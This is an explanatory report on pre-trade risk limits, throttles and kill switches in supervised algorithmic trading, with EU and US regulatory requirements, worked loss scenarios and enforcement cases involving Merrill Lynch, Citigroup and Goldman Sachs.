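# Risk limits and kill switches in human-supervised algorithmic trading

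## How automated trading works and who can stop it

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, futures and other financial instruments, deciding some or all of the details of each order, including whether and when to send it, its price and its size. Professional trading without such programs is now the exception in the EU, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. People still choose the strategy, watch the program run and set risk limits, which are numbers fixed in advance that a program's orders, positions or losses may not exceed. They can also use a kill switch, which blocks new orders and cancels unfilled ones.

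A firm's limits and kill switch apply only to its own trading. They work well when one firm's program goes wrong, but less well when prices are falling everywhere, because a firm that withdraws its orders leaves others with fewer orders to trade against. If many firms stop within the same few seconds, the market may have hardly any participants left, even though each firm may have acted prudently.

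### The order book

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of unfilled orders. As *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) explains, the book ranks buy orders from the highest price down and sell orders from the lowest price up, and orders at the same price trade oldest first. The spread is the gap between the highest buying price (the bid) and the lowest selling price (the ask).

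A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and stays in the order book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order has no price limit and trades at whatever prices are available. *Understanding Order Types*, an investor bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the example of a market order to buy 1,000 shares when the best offer is $3.00, where 500 shares may trade at $3.00 and the other 500 at a higher price. A stop order becomes a market order when the price reaches a set trigger. A stop order to sell therefore adds a seller just after the price has dropped, with no guarantee of the price the seller will get.

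*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) works through a real order book for Microsoft shares. An order arrives to buy 2,000 shares at up to $24.08. Sellers are offering 1,000 shares at $24.069, 500 at $24.07 and 200 at $24.08. The order buys all 1,700, paying slightly more at each step, and the remaining 300 shares join the buying side of the book. Those 1,700 shares were the market depth on the selling side, which is the quantity of unfilled orders available to trade against near the current price. A market order would have kept buying at the next seller's price, whatever it was.

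Much of that depth comes from market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell and hope to earn the spread. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/578* (2016), a firm counts as a market maker, roughly, if on half the trading days in a month it posts buying and selling quotes together, of similar size and at competitive prices, for at least half of the trading day. The firm must then sign an agreement with the exchange to keep doing so. Anyone can trade against a market maker's quotes, so its traders will want to withdraw them first when they no longer trust their own prices.

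### Algorithms that pick trades and algorithms that carry them out

An investment decision algorithm determines which instrument to buy or sell. An order execution algorithm carries out the trade after a person or another program has made that choice. The common kind takes an institution's order, typically too large to trade all at once without moving the price, and feeds it into the market in small pieces over time (SEC, 2014).

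A supervisor is the person on the trading desk or in risk control who watches an algorithm and may stop it. The supervisor can check an execution algorithm against its target. If the instruction was to sell 200,000 shares and the program has sold 250,000, something has gone wrong. A decision algorithm has no such target, so a surprising trade may be a mistake or may be what the firm built the program to find.

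The supervisor does not write the orders in either case. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015) describes traders who adjust how aggressively an algorithm trades, within boundaries, while the algorithm generates the orders in response to market signals. The group's members are financial regulators, not supervisors in the sense used here.

### One order, from instruction to exchange

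Two regulations help determine who must be able to stop an order. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), known as the US market access rule, requires brokers with access to an exchange to check orders before they go out, using controls the brokers run themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to test, limit and monitor their algorithms and to be able to withdraw their orders.

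Suppose a portfolio manager at a hedge fund decides to sell 200,000 shares of one company by the end of the afternoon. The fund's trader enters this as a parent order, picks an execution algorithm, and gives it a finishing time and a lowest acceptable price. The order is easy to stop at this stage. The manager can change their mind, the trader can question the size, and a pre-trade control (a check on an order before it reaches the exchange) can catch an extra zero.

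Then the algorithm cuts the parent order into child orders. Beason and Wahal (2020), in *Trading Algorithms*, studied 2.3 million parent orders from clients of one big provider of execution algorithms between 2012 and 2016. These produced 300 million child orders, or about 130 each. The clients wanted to trade $675 billion, but the child orders added up to $2.1 trillion, presumably because the algorithms kept cancelling unfilled child orders and sending replacements. Nobody approves orders one by one at that rate. The trader in charge can stop the algorithm, and RTS 6 requires a second person, from a risk function independent of the trader, to be watching. ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk as independent, nor an IT department, which lacks the powers to challenge a trader.

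A limit on the size of each child order does not limit their total. If the limit is 1,000 shares and the algorithm gets stuck in a loop, it could send 500 orders of that size. Each order would pass the check, but the fund would have offered 500,000 shares instead of the 200,000 it meant to sell. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the parent order, each child order, and the running total of child orders.

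Child orders leave the fund through its gateway, the software that connects it to the outside world. This is the last place where the fund can stop an order before anybody else receives it. A person can close the gateway altogether, but the checks on individual orders have to be automatic because orders can go out too fast for a person to review. In the SEC's example, a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody notices for two minutes.

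Most funds are not members of the exchange and trade under a broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for everything that happens under it. With direct market access, as the SEC uses the term, the client's orders pass through the broker's systems on their way to the exchange, while with sponsored access they bypass those systems. Some brokers used to apply no checks to sponsored orders ("naked" access), and so could be unaware of trading in their own name, until the market access rule ended the practice. EU brokers, too, must apply their own controls, separate from any the client runs. A broker can also cut off a client. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from FIA, the futures industry's trade association, recommends that a broker's kill switch be able to stop one customer's trading without affecting the others, and that the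 customer be unable to reverse it.

For many asset managers, the broker also slices the orders. In the process that Beason and Wahal describe, the manager merges the orders of several funds into one block and hands it to a broker's algorithm, which splits it up. This puts the manager's staff one step further from the controls that stop trading. FIA notes that if a customer routing orders through a broker loses its connection, the exchange typically receives no cancellation, and someone has to contact the broker to have the orders cancelled by hand.

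The exchange is last in the chain (or, for some US share orders, an alternative trading venue or an off-exchange market maker). It can reject an order, cancel a firm's waiting orders when the connection drops, and give authorised staff at the firm or the broker a separate channel for cancelling. Unlike anyone earlier in the chain, it can also impose a trading halt, which stops everyone from trading a security or a whole market.

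The same check may recur at several of these points for different reasons. In FIA's example, a trader caps order size to stay within the firm's own risk appetite, a broker caps it based on a review of that customer, and an exchange caps it so that one order cannot swamp the market. Each also has different information. The fund's staff know what the order is for. The broker sees only the part of the fund's business that comes through it. The exchange sees every firm's orders on its own market, but not the reasons behind them. The fund's staff are therefore best placed to tell that a program is faulty, but they have little way of knowing that dozens of other firms are stopping at the same moment.

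### Human approval under EU law

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". Some firms have a trader confirm each order before it goes out, and this wording gives them some basis for thinking that the rules on algorithmic trading don't apply to them.

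ESMA still rejects this reading because the definition excludes systems that determine no trading parameters, such as those that only pass an order to an exchange, confirm it or process the completed trade. A program that sets the price, quantity or timing has determined a parameter, even if a person then approves the result. For a system to fall outside the definition, people would have to set every parameter themselves.

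A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading, provided no algorithm then executes the trade. A simple router that only sends an order to a venue does not count either, but a "smart" router that also sets other details of the order does. Any program that slices orders automatically also counts, so the hedge fund's trader is doing algorithmic trading no matter how closely she watches the screen.

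This matters because RTS 6 does not directly apply to firms that trade without algorithms, although ESMA still expects them to guard against erroneous orders. The briefing is not binding, and the words "limited or no human intervention" presumably limit the definition of algorithmic trading. A firm whose traders really do rework every order may therefore have an argument that it falls outside the definition. That argument seems unlikely to succeed for a trader who clicks through a queue of a program's proposals.

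### A faulty algorithm and an abnormal market

Sometimes an algorithm is faulty while the rest of the market is trading normally. The Senior Supervisors Group cites Knight Capital, a US trading firm whose order-routing system malfunctioned in 2012. In a case like that, the right response is to stop the firm's orders immediately, because the market doesn't need them and every second of delay adds to the firm's exposure, the value it has at risk.

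At other times the algorithm works as designed, but the market is abnormal and the algorithm's assumptions no longer hold. Stopping it immediately is then much less obviously right. Stopping a program that is selling heavily may give prices room to recover, but stopping a market maker's program removes a buyer just when sellers need one. Slowing down, or quoting smaller amounts at a wider spread, might be better for both the firm and the market.

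The two dangers can be hard to tell apart. CFTC and SEC staff published *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010) after that day's flash crash, when US prices fell and recovered within minutes. *Market Event Findings*, as quoted by the SEC Historical Society, concluded that automated execution of a large sell order in a stressed market can set off extreme price moves, "especially if the automated execution algorithm does not take prices into account". Such an algorithm may do no harm for years, so ignoring price could fairly be called a design fault that only an abnormal market exposes.

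RTS 6 requires firms to test that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, that it keeps working effectively in stressed conditions, and that they can switch it off in those conditions "where necessary". The firm decides when that is necessary, and the decision is consequential. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithms have improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may worsen periods of unusual stress.

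Rapid price changes are the most visible sign of an abnormal market. FIA and the European Commission both describe stressed markets by significant short-term changes in price and volume. But speed alone is weak evidence, because prices also jump on real news. Thin depth is a separate condition that makes every order more dangerous, because a sale that the order book would normally absorb with little price change now pushes the price down several levels. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) reports that buying depth in the main US share-index future fell during the crash to about 1% of its level that morning.

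Doubtful data is harder to spot, because an algorithm can calculate perfectly from prices that are late or wrong. During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities ran 5 to 20 seconds late or longer, according to ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). At the SEC's rate of 1,000 orders a second, an algorithm could send 5,000 to 20,000 orders based on stale prices in that time. Message overload often accompanies doubtful data. Every order, amendment and cancellation is a message that the exchange's computers must process. When they fall behind, cancellations may wait in the queue with everything else, so the overload that makes someone want to stop trading can also delay the attempt to stop.

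EU law lets market makers stop quoting in the worst of these conditions. In stressed markets, exchanges with market-making schemes must offer incentives to keep quoting, which the European Commission justifies by the need to limit a sudden, large-scale withdrawal of liquidity (the ready supply of orders to trade against). In "exceptional circumstances", the duty to quote no longer applies. One such circumstance applies to a single firm, for example when its data feed fails. Others apply to the whole exchange: volatility extreme enough to trigger its safeguards in most of the instruments concerned, or disorderly trading with evidence of delays, multiple erroneous orders or insufficient capacity. The exchange must announce these exchange-wide circumstances publicly, and the announcement releases all its market makers from the duty at the same time.

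## Risk limits: what they measure and when they are checked

Which faults a risk limit can catch depends largely on what it measures, such as the size of an order or the money lost since the morning. A cap on order size stops an order with an extra zero, but it applies to each order separately, regardless of the thousand before it. A cap on losses covers the combined result of all those orders, but it takes effect only after the firm has lost the money.

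### Limits on a single order

A price collar rejects an order priced too far from a reference price, which is usually the current market price. An order passes if

reference price × (1 − collar) ≤ order price ≤ reference price × (1 + collar)

With a 2% collar and a reference price of $50, any order priced from $49 to $51 gets through. The collar catches misplaced decimal points and programs that have miscalculated a price. It will miss a wrong price based on bad data if the reference price comes from the same data.

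The collar moves with the market because its reference price does. If a faulty program keeps buying and each purchase pushes the price up by 0.01%, the price will have risen by about 10.5% after 1,000 purchases, even though no single order was far from the latest price. RTS 6 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017) requires collars to work over a specified period as well as order by order, which would catch this drift.

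FIA notes that exchanges' price bands may become too narrow in stressed conditions or in thinly traded products such as options, and some exchanges then widen them. A firm's own price collar can presumably become too narrow in the same way, and would then reject sensible orders just when the market is short of them.

Maximum order volume caps the number of shares or contracts in an order. Maximum order value caps that number multiplied by the order's price. Firms need both, because 10,000 shares may cost $20,000 in one company and $5 million in another. A value cap can also miss a large order if its price is mistyped. If someone enters an order to sell 1 million shares of a $50 stock and mistypes the lowest acceptable price as $0.50, the computed value is only $500,000, but the order will start trading near $50 and could bring in tens of millions of dollars. A volume cap or a price collar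 would stop this order.

FIA says these checks should run again whenever a program amends an order. Otherwise a program could send an order for 100 shares and then change it to 100,000. FIA also recommends that systems block every order in an instrument that has no size limit, so that forgetting to set one stops trading in that instrument instead of allowing orders of any size. ESMA expects EU firms to check all their orders, however small, including market makers' quotes, since anyone can trade against a quote once it reaches the exchange.

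Exchanges run similar checks. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires trading venues to apply price collars and caps on order value and volume. ESMA does not let firms rely on the exchange's checks alone. An exchange that checks orders one at a time will also let through a large number of small ones, just as the firm did.

### Limits on speed and repetition

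A message limit, or throttle, caps how many messages a firm or program sends in a given time:

messages sent in the last second ≤ maximum

A message rate limit catches programs that send orders, or cancel and replace them, far faster than their designers intended. It also protects other firms. FIA explains that a burst of messages from one trader can leave others still processing old messages when new ones arrive.

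FIA says a throttle should never reject a cancellation. Otherwise, a firm in trouble could be stuck with orders it was trying to withdraw. But the message limits in RTS 6 cover cancellations as well as new orders and amendments. A firm could count cancellations towards its limit but block only new orders and amendments once it reaches the limit. It is unclear whether this would fully satisfy the wording of RTS 6.

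Some loops run slowly. A program that wrongly buys 200 shares every ten seconds will never trouble a message throttle. A repeated-execution throttle can catch it by counting how many times a strategy has traded and gone back into the market without a person stepping in:

executions since a person last intervened ≤ maximum

If the maximum is 20, the slow loop stops after 200 seconds. The program then stays off until an authorised person turns it back on. But many algorithms repeat themselves in normal operation, so a low maximum will interrupt healthy programs. FIA recommends that the trading firm, rather than its broker or the exchange, set the maximum, because the right number depends on the strategy and market conditions.

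A more direct check compares child orders with the parent order they came from:

shares bought or sold so far + shares in unfilled child orders ≤ size of the parent order

The sum has to exclude cancelled orders, because execution algorithms cancel and replace orders so often. It should exclude an order only after the exchange confirms the cancellation, since the order can still trade while the cancel request is on its way.

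ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, which catches loops in which each child order is acceptable by itself. But a decision algorithm may have no parent order, so a firm needs to check some other running total, such as its position.

### Position, exposure and credit

A firm that has bought more of something than it has sold has a long position. If it has sold more than it has bought, it has a short position. A position limit caps both. FIA stresses that the calculation must include unfilled orders as well as completed trades:

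position + unfilled buy orders ≤ maximum long position

position − unfilled sell orders ≥ −(maximum short position)

Suppose a firm's maximum long position is 10,000 shares, and it holds 6,000 and has unfilled orders to buy 3,000 more. A new order to buy 2,000 would pass a check that counts only current holdings, but if all the buy orders fill, the firm will hold 11,000. Subtracting unfilled sell orders from unfilled buy orders would be a mistake, because in a falling market all the buy orders may fill while none of the sell orders do.

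The count also has to update quickly. RTS 6 requires firms to include every order in their pre-trade calculations as soon as they send it. If a program sends 100 orders a second for 200 shares each, a count that updates once a second can be 20,000 shares behind.

To calculate exposure, the firm multiplies the worst-case position in each instrument by its price and adds the results. It can do this for a program, a trader, a desk or the whole firm. The level matters because if ten desks each have a $5 million limit and all buy the same share, the firm can hold $50 million of it without any desk exceeding its limit. RTS 6 calls for exposure controls at several of these levels "where appropriate". For derivatives, such as futures and options, it also requires limits on long and short positions in units that suit the instrument.

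A position limit in one trading system may cover only the trades made through that system, because firms often use several systems and brokers and may be unable to determine their starting positions quickly and accurately. FIA acknowledges this weakness. It describes such a limit as a "speed bump" against accidental overtrading and says firms should back it up with checks after the trade.

Credit limits deal with the risk that a customer cannot pay for its trades, and capital limits tie a firm's exposure to its own financial resources. In their simplest form both look like this:

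exposure already taken on + value of the new order ≤ credit or capital threshold

The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to make this check before the trade and to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total.

FIA places credit controls after the trade in futures markets. A customer may use several brokers at once, so no single broker can calculate the customer's true exposure until reports of completed trades come in. That justifies credit checks after the trade, but it is a weak reason to omit them beforehand. A broker can set a limit for each customer, test every order against it, and revise the limit as trade reports arrive. This check would be cruder than a full credit calculation, but it could stop an order before it trades.

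### Losses and bad data

An intraday loss limit caps how much a program, trader or firm may lose in a day. For a program that starts the day holding nothing and only buys before it sells, the calculation is

loss = money spent − money received from sales − current value of what it still holds

If an algorithm buys 1,000 shares at $50 and the price falls to $49.80, it has lost $200, even though it has sold nothing. A loss limit is especially useful because nobody has to foresee the fault, since losses from bad code, a bad strategy and bad luck all count toward the same total.

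But the loss figure arrives late and depends on the price the firm uses to value its holdings. A firm that reaches the limit may also have to sell its position at a bad time. FIA treats daily loss limits as a form of credit control, and recommends alerts at lower levels so that the broker and the customer can talk before the customer reaches the limit.

Data-integrity checks test what goes into the program instead of what comes out. The simplest is a limit on age:

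time now − time of the last price update ≤ maximum age

Other checks compare a new price with the previous one or with a recent average, or test whether the spread is unusually wide. When a check fails, FIA recommends blocking the program's orders and alerting someone to investigate. It also recommends running the same tests on figures that the firm calculates from market data, since a faulty formula can produce wrong figures from correct prices.

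An age check detects a data feed that has gone silent, but it can miss one that keeps updating with old prices, which is roughly what happened with the New York Stock Exchange's late quotes in the flash crash of 2010. Comparing prices across exchanges may help detect old prices. A real crash is a harder problem because it can look much like bad data. If many firms use similar thresholds, a sudden but real fall could cause all of them to block their own orders within about a second of each other.

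### Before the order leaves and after it trades

A pre-trade control can prevent a trade, while monitoring after the trade can only affect what the firm does next. But post-trade monitoring covers things that can't be measured when an order is checked, such as the price the firm actually got.

Real-time monitoring can lead to a broader response than a pre-trade block, which normally stops one order. According to ESMA, an alert from this monitoring may lead a firm to stop an algorithm in one instrument, stop it everywhere, cut off one client, or use the kill switch. RTS 6 gives firms up to five seconds after the event to generate these alerts, which is slow relative to an algorithm, though quick for a person.

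Checks after the trade also test whether the earlier checks had the right inputs. A position limit is unreliable if the firm's record of its position is wrong. If a software fault loses the reports of completed trades, the program may buy all day while its recorded position stays at zero. Many exchanges send a "drop copy", a separate report of a firm's trades in close to real time, which the firm can compare with its own records. RTS 6 requires firms to make this comparison in real time if the exchange or broker supplies the information in real time.

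The Senior Supervisors Group warns that when limits are checked only at the end of the day, a large unintended position can build up during trading before the checks take effect. RTS 6 requires firms that clear trades for clients, and so stand behind those clients' obligations to the clearing house, to set position limits for them and monitor their positions against those limits as close to real time as possible.

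A limit also needs a mechanism to enforce it. Knight Capital had a position limit on the account where its unwanted trades accumulated in 2012, but the limit was not linked to an automatic block on orders, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

### A runaway loop

Suppose a program gets stuck in a loop and sends 100 orders a second, each to buy 200 shares at $50. Each order is worth $10,000, so if every order fills immediately, the program buys $1 million of shares every second. Assume also that slippage, the gap between the price a trader expects and the price they get, costs the firm 0.1%. The firm then pays $50 for shares it could sell for only $49.95.

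For a parent order of 50,000 shares, the table shows the point at which each limit would trip if it were the only one in place.

| Limit | Setting | When it trips | Bought by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value | $50,000 | Never | No ceiling |
| Price collar | 2% | Never, if the price holds steady | No ceiling |
| Message throttle | 50 a second | About half a second | $500,000 |
| Repeated-execution throttle | 100 executions | 1 second | $1 million |
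| Parent order total | 50,000 shares | 2.5 seconds | $2.5 million |
| Exposure limit | $5 million | 5 seconds | $5 million |
| Intraday loss limit | $250,000 | 250 seconds | $250 million |

The loss limit allows fifty times as much buying as the exposure limit, even though $250,000 is only a twentieth of $5 million. The program loses $10 on each order, or $1,000 a second, so it takes more than four minutes to lose $250,000. By then the firm owns 5 million unwanted shares.

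The delay could be even longer in a real market. Such heavy buying would push the price up, so the shares the program bought first would show a profit on paper. The firm might appear to be making money until the buying stopped and the price fell back.

A human response would also take longer than most automatic ones. If an alert takes the full five seconds that RTS 6 allows, and the supervisor needs another 30 seconds to read it and act, the program will have bought $35 million of shares by then.

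The firm needs the other limits in the table as well as the message throttle. If the throttle shuts the program down when it trips, the damage stops at $500,000. If it only rejects the excess orders, the program continues at 50 orders a second, and the firm reaches its $5 million exposure limit after ten seconds instead of five. A loop that sends 40 orders a second would not trip the throttle at all, and the exposure limit would stop it after 12.5 seconds.

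Now suppose the faulty program alternates between buying and selling, sending 20 orders each way every second. Its position stays close to zero, so it never reaches the exposure limit, and 40 messages a second is within the message throttle. With the same slippage of 0.1% on everything it trades, it loses $400 a second. The loss limit stops it after 625 seconds, a little over ten minutes. The repeated-execution throttle would stop it after 2.5 seconds, but if the firm has set that throttle too high or left it out, only the loss limit remains.

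Layered limits help when they measure different things. The Senior Supervisors Group recommends "defense-in-depth", a term from information security for placing several varied controls at several points in a process. If the firm in this example applied the same $50,000 order limit in the program, at the gateway, at the broker and at the exchange, the loop would pass all four checks.

Extra layers can also trip when a firm's programs are working properly. Price collars, data checks, exposure limits and loss limits all depend on market prices, so a violent price move can trip them at many firms at once. Order volume limits, repeated-execution throttles and parent order totals depend mainly on the firm's own activity. A firm that wants to catch its own faults without leaving the market every time prices jump should therefore rely on these three as far as it can. It still needs the price-based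 controls, because a firm can trade exactly as it intended and still be ruined by a price move.

### What the rules require

The US market access rule requires a broker's controls to be "reasonably designed" to limit its financial exposure. Besides enforcing credit and capital thresholds, the broker must reject orders that exceed suitable price or size limits, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The rule does not set numerical limits or mention message throttles or repeated-execution throttles. But a runaway loop sends duplicate orders over a short period, so a broker whose controls let one through would struggle to argue that they were reasonably designed.

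The rule requires the financial controls to be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. The broker may delegate certain regulatory checks, such as whether a person may trade a particular security, to a customer that is itself a registered broker or dealer and knows the end customer better. The broker remains responsible for those checks. Its surveillance staff must get immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply.

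Article 15 of RTS 6 requires five controls: price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes, message limits and repeated-execution throttles. Firms must also set market and credit risk limits, and automatically block orders that could breach the firm's own risk thresholds or that come from a trader without permission to trade the instrument. ESMA expects a firm to use all five controls for each instrument it trades by algorithm. If one doesn't apply, or another control already serves the same purpose, the firm must justify the omission in its annual self-assessment.

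RTS 6 adds limits for newly launched algorithms. Before deployment, the firm must cap the number of instruments and trading venues the algorithm uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and the size of its positions. These limits are useful because a new algorithm may have faults that nobody has found yet. Firms must also test each year whether their systems and controls can cope with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. A risk check that slows down under heavy load could let exposure build up when the check is needed.

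FIA's best practices are voluntary and in some places go further than either regulation. They include data-integrity checks, which neither the US rule nor Article 15 lists among its required controls, although ESMA mentions warnings about old data feeds as one suitable control for firms that trade without algorithms. FIA is more cautious than RTS 6 about message throttles, and warns that a universal requirement would be hard to fit to every strategy and instrument. RTS 6 partly addresses this objection, since it requires a limit but lets each firm choose the number.

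Recent work on RTS 6 has mostly concerned how firms apply it. ESMA's February 2026 briefing followed an EU-wide review of pre-trade controls, which regulators began after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but their practices differed widely and were not always robust. The briefing does not change Article 15.

The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. In autumn 2026 the FCA consulted on a small amendment to it, with comments closing on 6 November. National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions* reports that the amendment would remove short-selling flags, which mark sales of borrowed shares, from the records firms must keep. The proposal is part of a wider overhaul of transaction reporting due in April 2028 and does not affect trading limits.

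In August 2025 the FCA published a review of ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls, often adjusted to the type of algorithm and asset, according to Mondaq's *FCA Findings Following UK Review Of Algorithmic Trading Controls*. But Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the controls. If nobody is responsible for updating a limit, it can be sound when it is set and badly out of date a year later.

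## How the limits are set, and who may override them

A limit is useless if it is too high for any order to reach, or if the trader it restrains can switch it off. Regulators have fined banks for both failings. Choosing the number, known as calibration, is a compromise, because tightening a limit to stop more bad orders also blocks more good ones.

### Choosing the number

A firm can express a limit on order size as a percentage of average daily volume (ADV), the number of a company's shares traded on a typical day. An order for 50,000 shares is trivial in a stock that trades 20 million shares a day, but it is about 83% of the average daily volume in a stock that trades 60,000.

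Suppose a stock trades 1 million shares a day, and a desk sends 1,000 correct orders in it each month: 900 for 5,000 shares, 90 for 30,000 and 10 for 150,000. Once a month, someone also sends an order with an extra zero, and each order is equally likely to be the one mistyped. The mistaken order is usually for 50,000 shares, sometimes for 300,000 and very rarely for 1.5 million.

Suppose also that those three mistakes would cost the firm $5,000, $100,000 and $2 million. The cost rises faster than the size because a big order pushes the price further. Blocking a correct order costs $100 in delay and staff time. Then

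expected monthly cost = correct orders blocked × $100 + the sum, over the mistakes that pass, of (chance of the mistake × its cost)

| Limit | In shares | Correct orders blocked | Largest mistake that passes | Expected monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of ADV | 20,000 | 100 | None | $10,000 |
| 10% of ADV | 100,000 | 10 | 50,000 shares | $5,500 |
| 40% of ADV | 400,000 | 0 | 300,000 shares | $13,500 |
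| 500% of ADV | 5 million | 0 | 1.5 million shares | $33,500 |

The 10% limit is the cheapest of the four, even though it lets through nine mistakes out of ten, because those mistakes are small.

The result depends heavily on what it costs to block a good order. If the cost is $1,000 instead of $100, the 40% limit becomes cheaper than the 10% limit ($13,500 against $14,500). That cost is plausible when prices are moving fast and the blocked order is a hedge, a trade meant to offset a risk the firm already has. So traders who ask for looser limits in a volatile market may be right.

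But this calculation counts only the firm's own costs. A mistaken sale of 300,000 shares also hurts anyone whose stop order it triggers, and the firm doesn't pay for that. Counting the harm to others would favour a tighter limit than the firm would choose, which is probably the best argument for regulators to take an interest in the limit.

ESMA expects the trading, risk management and compliance functions to set pre-trade controls together, with support from IT. It also expects firms to document their method and base it on quantitative data. The trading desk knows best what a blocked order costs, but it has an interest in high limits.

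### Merrill Lynch: limits too high to matter

At Merrill Lynch, senior managers of the business units set many of the thresholds, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a lawyer's summary of the case. As of July 2011, most orders from the unit serving institutional equity investors faced a hard block at $250 million and another at 5 million to 25 million shares.

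Merrill Lynch set a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). That limit would have allowed a single order equal to about 63 days of trading. After the investigation began, Merrill cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000.

The SEC found that Merrill's erroneous orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Two stocks, Anadarko Petroleum and Qualys, each fell 99% and recovered within seconds. Google fell nearly 3% in less than a second. Merrill paid a $12.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and six exchanges fined it another $3 million, according to ICE's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016).

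Lower limits were clearly necessary, but some of these mistakes had more to do with how an order was executed than with its size. SEC Actions describes a customer who wanted to trade 200,000 shares of Tyco over the course of a day. A Merrill trader accidentally sent the whole order for immediate execution, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In the Qualys case, Merrill used the wrong algorithm to enter a customer's order to sell 381,020 shares.

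A limit of 50,000 shares on parent orders (the original instructions) would have caught both mistakes, but it would also have blocked both orders even if Merrill had handled them correctly. The same limit on each order sent to the exchange would have caught the mistakes and still let an algorithm execute the customer's order in small pieces. A firm therefore needs a fairly high limit on parent orders and a much lower one on each order it sends to the exchange.

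### Hard blocks and soft blocks

A hard block stops an order that exceeds a limit, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who can confirm the order or drop it. ESMA says EU firms that trade by algorithm must have hard blocks, and strongly recommends soft blocks.

Using both soft and hard blocks makes the compromise easier. In the example above, the desk could put a soft block at 10% of ADV and a hard block at 40%. The trader would then spend a few seconds confirming each of the ten large correct orders each month, and would have a chance to catch a mistaken order for 300,000 shares. This helps only if the trader actually checks the order, so ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block require active input, such as retyping the order's details. It also wants monitoring staff to see soft blocks and to get an alert when several trigger together.

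A firm needs a documented procedure for setting hard blocks, involving at least the trading, risk management and compliance functions, and risk management and compliance must take part in any change. The same involvement is ideal for soft blocks, but a firm may let the desk or even individual traders set the limits, provided it trains them.

ESMA does not count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can lift it, whatever the firm calls it. Getting someone else's consent does not change this unless a thorough review of the limit comes first. People on a desk usually share the same profit target and time pressure, so a colleague's approval is a weak check. RTS 6 does let a firm send a correct order that was blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, and only if the risk management function verifies it and a designated person authorises it.

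A trader who can't lift a block may still be able to change the limit that triggers it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety and soundness of large UK banks and investment firms, describes such a case in its *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading business. It found that between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum trade value in a system that quotes prices to clients. The traders did not know that they needed a risk committee's approval. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so they were probably routine adjustments rather than attempts to get round the rules. Still, a limit that traders adjust about 70 times a month without approval is not a hard block in ESMA's sense.

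Traders can also get around a limit by slicing an order. If a hard block stops orders above 40,000 shares, a trader who wants to sell 100,000 can send two orders of 40,000 and one of 20,000. ESMA treats this as an indirect override and says traders should not be able to do it. A firm can hardly ban slicing, because execution algorithms routinely slice orders, so it has to check the running total as well as the size of each order, as it does for child orders.

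Even a legitimate decision to split an order that exceeds a limit can go wrong if the people making it understand only part of the trade. In May 2018, according to the PRA, a Citigroup client wanted to move a position from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded a limit of €20 million per order. Citigroup's electronic execution desk split the purchase in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares with no price limit, just before the closing auction ended. The desk didn't know that the order was half of a pair, and it didn't see until after the auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

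### Goldman Sachs: safeguards that staff lifted

Goldman Sachs had message throttles for options, which it called circuit breakers, that automatically shut off outgoing orders when the message rate passed a certain level. These throttles did trigger during a serious malfunction.

On 20 August 2013, Goldman introduced software to match its own options orders with those of clients. These internal orders should have gone to an exchange only after finding a match. The SEC (2015) found that a configuration error turned them into live orders and priced them all at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began.

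According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, when the throttles cut in, Goldman's staff repeatedly lifted them before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that an employee in the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems believed he had the authority to lift them, and that nobody objected. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policy on the throttles and that the staff responsible for them did not fully understand the policy.

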